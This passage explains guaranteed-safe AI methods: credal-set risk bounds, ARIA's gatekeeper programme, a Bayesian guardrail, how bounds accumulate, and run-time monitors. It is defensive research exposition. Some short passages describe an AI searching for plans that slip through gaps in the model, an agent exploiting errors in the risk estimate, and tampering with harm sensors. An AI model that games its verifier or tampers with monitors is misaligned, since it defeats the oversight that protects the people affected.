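where $\mathcal{M}$ contains every model the set allows and $\tau$ is a threshold that, ideally, the public would help to set.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. The approval rule needs at least level 9, a figure that is never below the true upper probability in the model. At level 6 the estimate is certain to be right only if the verifier runs forever, so it may be too low on the day of the decision. A verifier can also run for as long as needed and return ever narrower intervals, and the operator can approve once the upper end is below $\tau$. (The printed definition has this condition backwards, so its intervals could only grow.)

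### One approval and one refusal

Suppose an AI system that manages an electricity grid proposes two ways of rerouting power before a possible storm. The harm is a hospital blackout, and the threshold for its probability is 0.01. The probability of the storm is between 0.01 and 0.04, and without it there is no blackout. If the storm comes, the probability of a blackout is 0.1 to 0.2 under plan A, 0.1 to 0.3 under plan B, and exactly 0.5 if the system does nothing.

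| Option | Probability of a blackout | Difference from doing nothing | Probability of causing a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.001 to 0.008 | −0.016 to −0.003 | 0 to 0.008 |
| Plan B | 0.001 to 0.012 | −0.016 to −0.002 | 0 to 0.012 |
| Nothing | 0.005 to 0.020 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier approves plan A because its upper probability is $0.04 \times 0.2 = 0.008$. It rejects plan B, whose upper probability is 0.012, although the midpoints of B's intervals would give only 0.005.

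If B were the only plan on offer, refusing it would leave the hospital with a blackout probability of up to 0.02. The second column shows that B is better than doing nothing under every model in the set. To establish this, the verifier has to subtract the blackout probability of doing nothing from that of B within each model. Subtracting the separate bounds instead makes B look worse by up to $0.012 - 0.005 = 0.007$, because it pairs a likely storm under plan B with an unlikely one under doing nothing.

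The last column counts only blackouts that would not have happened if the system had done nothing. The probabilities in the example don't determine this figure, because they don't specify whether the storms that cause blackouts under plan B would have caused them anyway. If nothing is known about that, all of B's blackouts could be new, and the upper probability stays at 0.012. If engineers can show that B only adds a spare line, so that every blackout under B would also have happened without it, the upper probability drops to 0 and B passes.

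Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a broader definition, in which an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default level and at least one alternative action would have led to a better outcome. By that definition, doing nothing can also cause harm if plan A would have kept the lights on.

Refusing a plan is not always safe. Switching off the controller of a moving car could cause a crash, for example, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The backup needs its own guarantee, preferably one with weaker assumptions.

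### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a planned *gatekeeper* for it. Frontier AI models would help experts write the world model, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. A simple checker would test each proof, and a backup policy would take over whenever verification failed. The specification would set an upper bound on the probability of harm that would not have occurred if the AI had done nothing, as in the last column of the table.

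He wanted a single mathematical framework for Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and proposed using a convex set of distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that a process never finishes. Infra-Bayesian researchers had independently arrived at almost the same structure. One known problem was that the order of unrelated steps could change the answer. Participants in a programme workshop suggested addressing this by naming the unknown choices, as Liell-Cock and Staton do in their programming language.

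The plan also had a political aim. Dalrymple argued that if a demonstration convinced scientists that safeguarded AI could arrive within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI, rival developers would have reason to agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

In November 2025 the programme cancelled its machine-learning part and moved the £18 million to mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier models were improving so fast that many of the skills the programme had meant to develop would soon exist anyway.

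Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, keeps the worst-case bounds, the framework that covers both kinds of uncertainty, and the comparison with doing nothing. But Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, and there is less hope that all frontier developers would accept the bounds. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with verified software for cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Kosoy's project on learning theory as closed and Staton's on probability as active.

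### A bound from the theories that remain plausible

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, get their set of models from a Bayesian posterior. They start with a list of theories, finite or countably infinite, and give each a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' theorem updates these probabilities, and before each action a guardrail does the following:

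1. Rank the theories by posterior probability, highest first.
2. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the total for that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives the action, and refuse the action if this exceeds a threshold.

Let $P(i^*)$ be the prior probability of the true theory. By the theorem, if $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the figure in step 3 is never below the true probability of harm for any action. The data need not be independent.

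One divided by the true theory's posterior cannot grow on average, so the proof applies the betting argument behind confidence sequences to it. This shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior always stays above $\delta P(i^*)$, and hence above $\alpha$, so step 2 never removes the true theory.

Suppose three theories have equal priors and posteriors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Under these theories, an action's probability of causing harm is 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.3, respectively. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0167. With $\alpha = 0.016$, the guardrail drops the third theory, and the bound is 0.002. For 99% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0033, which keeps the third theory and raises the bound to 0.3. The posterior average probability of harm is about 0.0033, so the 95% bound, though meant to be cautious, is lower than the ordinary Bayesian estimate.

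Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a ten-armed bandit that explodes if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so the theorem requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence and guarantees nothing if $\alpha$ is above about 0.001. The guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was large, it usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5.

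The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list, that the designer can give a lower bound on its prior probability, and that someone can compute the posteriors. Bengio and colleagues' open problems include how to compute the posteriors and the risk that an agent might learn to exploit errors in an approximate estimate. Their version of the theorem for independent data doesn't need $\alpha$, but it holds only after an unknown number of observations.

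The first assumption is the realizability assumption that infra-Bayesianism is meant to weaken. In *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen try to relax it differently, using models that make predictions only in some situations, such as a weather model that makes no predictions about politics. They report a similar bound that applies when an accurate partial model is active.

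The designer thus has much the same burden with a credal set as with this list of theories, since either must contain the truth. The Bayesian set narrows by itself as data arrive, but it depends on the priors. This dependence matters little with a few well-studied theories but a great deal with a million, where an equal prior for each would require $\alpha$ below 0.00000005 for 95% confidence.

### How bounds grow over many steps

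If a system fails with probability $p$ at each step, the probability that it fails at least once in $n$ steps is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table shows how the bounds on this probability grow with $n$ when $p$ is between one in a million and one in 10,000.

| Steps | Lower probability of failure | Upper probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
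| 100,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% |

These bounds require the interval to hold at each step whatever has happened before, but they don't assume that failures at different steps are independent. If the interval holds only on average over histories, the upper probability for 10,000 steps is the sum of the limits for the individual steps, which is 100%.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the same formula for errors in the model itself. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe in the model stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and 10,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%, even if the proof is perfect.

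A threshold for single actions can therefore permit a disastrous plan. In the exploding bandit, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. Over 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%. Risk also accumulates across plans. If the grid operator approved a plan at the threshold of 0.01 every day, the probability that the hospital loses power at least once in a year could be as high as 97%. To keep the yearly probability below 0.01, the daily threshold would have to be about 0.000027.

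Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before renewal. A permit for 100 steps brings the upper probability of failure down to 1%, but a hundred renewals with the same interval bring it back to 63%. Renewals help only if something happens between them, such as an inspection that finds worn parts or new data that narrow the interval. A backup that catches at least 99 of every 100 failures, whatever the history, would cut the bound for all 10,000 steps to 1%.

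### Tracing a useless bound to its source

An upper probability of 63% may mean that the system is dangerous, or only that the model is too imprecise to give a tighter bound. An engineer can find out which by changing one part of the model at a time and solving it again. Most of these changes break the guarantee, so their results are useful only for diagnosis.

| Possible source | Temporary change | Sign that this is the source | Repair |
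|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Replace each interval with the observed frequency | The bound falls sharply | Sample the transitions that matter most |
| Linked probabilities that vary freely | Fix the shared unknown at several values in turn | Every result is far below the bound | Restore the link, or split the unknown's range |
| Coarse cells | Halve the cells, or use a set that fits the dynamics better | The bound falls with no new data | Refine where the bound is worst |
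| Long horizon | Solve for a tenth of the steps | The bound falls to an acceptable level | Add inspections or a backup |

Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and the system has run 10,000 test steps without a failure. At the error level used earlier for interval MDPs, the failure probability per step could be as high as 0.00083, which gives an upper probability of 56% that the plan fails. Using the observed failure frequency instead of the interval would give 0, so the bound is high because there is too little data. Ten times as many failure-free test steps would reduce it to 8%. Cutting the plan to 100 steps would also reduce it to 8%, with no loss if the job can be split into parts with a real inspection between them.

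Treating uncertain probabilities as independent when they are not loosens a worst-case bound only if the worst value at one step is a good value at another, as with the two gates in series. The bounds in the horizon table are no looser when the failure rate is fixed but unknown, because the highest rate is the worst one at every step.

The quickest check is often to read the solver's output, which records the worst-case distribution at each state. An engineer can look for combinations that make no physical sense, such as tyres that grip on one patch of ice and slip on the next. The engineer can also narrow one interval at a time to see which ones change the bound.

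### Tight bounds that are false

A loose bound usually leads to a refusal, which someone then questions. A tight bound from a credal set that excludes the true distribution is more dangerous because it leads to an approval. Suppose the figures for plan A came only from summer storms, and ice on the lines raises the probability of a blackout in a winter storm to 0.6. The true probability can then reach $0.04 \times 0.6 = 0.024$, three times the bound, even though every step of the proof is correct.

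A deployed system can also change the conditions that justified its credal set. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people driving more aggressively around autonomous cars after getting used to them. A million safe early miles would then be weak evidence that later miles will be safe.

An AI system that submits plans until one passes will tend to find plans whose dangers the model leaves out. Searching for plans therefore makes an omission in the model worse, just as it makes the error worse when learned intervals don't contain the true value.

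A set learned from data may not contain the true distribution. If the probability of this is at most $\delta$, the overall probability of harm can be as high as $\delta$ plus the bound. At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), plan A's bound rises from 0.008 to 0.058, well above the 0.01 threshold. The plan meets the threshold only if $\delta$ is at most 0.002.

### Three checks and their blind spots

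To test coverage, the modeller builds the credal set from some of the records and checks whether it fits the held-out ones. Suppose the held-out records contain 40 storms under plan A. The model allows a blackout probability of at most 0.2 per storm, so the expected number of blackouts is at most eight. If there were 16, the set is probably wrong, because the probability of 16 or more is only 0.003 even under the member of the set that makes it most likely.

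The test often misses errors in the probabilities of rare events. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in 10,000 but the model gives it less than one in a million, 1,000 held-out runs will contain no catastrophe about 90% of the time. Held-out records also have the same gaps as the data they came from. Splitting records of summer storms at random cannot reveal the effect of ice, so the modeller should hold out whole seasons or sites. If the modeller keeps adjusting the set until it passes, the held-out records become part of the data used to fit it and no longer provide an independent test.

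The modeller can test the approval by widening the credal set until the decision flips. Plan A's upper probability reaches 0.01 if the limit on the storm's probability rises from 0.04 to 0.05, or if the limit on the probability of a blackout in a storm rises from 0.2 to 0.25. Either limit can rise by 25% on its own, but if both rise together, each can rise by only about 12%. The modeller can also let a small share of the probability fall on any outcome at all. The decision then flips at a share of 0.002, so the approval holds only if the model fails completely on fewer than about one day in 500. A reviewer can ask for evidence that such failures are that rare.

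How far the credal set can be widened before the decision changes does not measure how likely the set is to contain the truth. Widening also covers only the kinds of error the modeller allows for. However large it is, a KL ball gives no probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the estimate, and widening the failure intervals does not add a power supply that is missing from the graph.

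*Run-time monitoring.* While the plan runs, a monitor looks for observations that every model in the set makes implausible. Suppose the model allows a line to overheat with probability at most 0.01 in any hour, whatever happened before. An imaginary gambler bets 5% of their wealth each hour on overheating, at odds of 99 to 1. Their wealth is multiplied by 5.95 in an hour with overheating and by 0.95 in an hour without. The monitor raises an alarm if the gambler's wealth reaches 1,000 times its starting value. As with confidence sequences, if the model is right, the chance that this ever happens is at most 0.001. Eight overheated hours in the first hundred would multiply the starting wealth by about 14,000, which is enough to trigger the alarm.

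A monitor needs time to gather evidence, so it cannot warn of a failure that has no earlier symptoms. Widening the credal set makes the monitor less sensitive, and if the set contains every distribution, the monitor can never raise an alarm. The monitor also relies on sensor records, which may be wrong if the sensors fail or someone tampers with them. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related case, in which one theory predicts harm and another predicts *recorded* harm. The data cannot distinguish the two theories until the recording first fails. If the guardrail still keeps both, and the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

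### What a report of a guarantee must state

Dalrymple and colleagues point to other safety-critical industries, where developers must list every assumption behind a risk figure and regulators can challenge each one. For a bound over a credal set, the list should include:

- the harm, the threshold and the length of time the bound covers, including how many similar approvals may follow
- whether the bound limits all harm, the difference from a default, or only the harm that the plan causes, and what the default is
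- the exact policy that was verified, and the backup with its own guarantee
- the outcomes in the model, the shape and size of the set, and every transition with probability zero
- which failures the model treats as independent, which unknowns it links, and whether nature may choose again at every step
- where the data came from, how many runs were really independent, when sampling stopped, and the probability that the set misses the truth
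- the bound itself, the software, and whether its stopping rule gives a sound bound or an estimate
- the results of the three checks, including failed attempts and the smallest widening that flips the decision
- the observations that end the approval, and who acts on them.

For plan A, such a report would give the upper probability of 0.008 for one day and state that the evidence covers only summer storms. It would also state that the approval would be withdrawn if the forecast probability of a storm rose to 0.05 or if ice formed on the lines.
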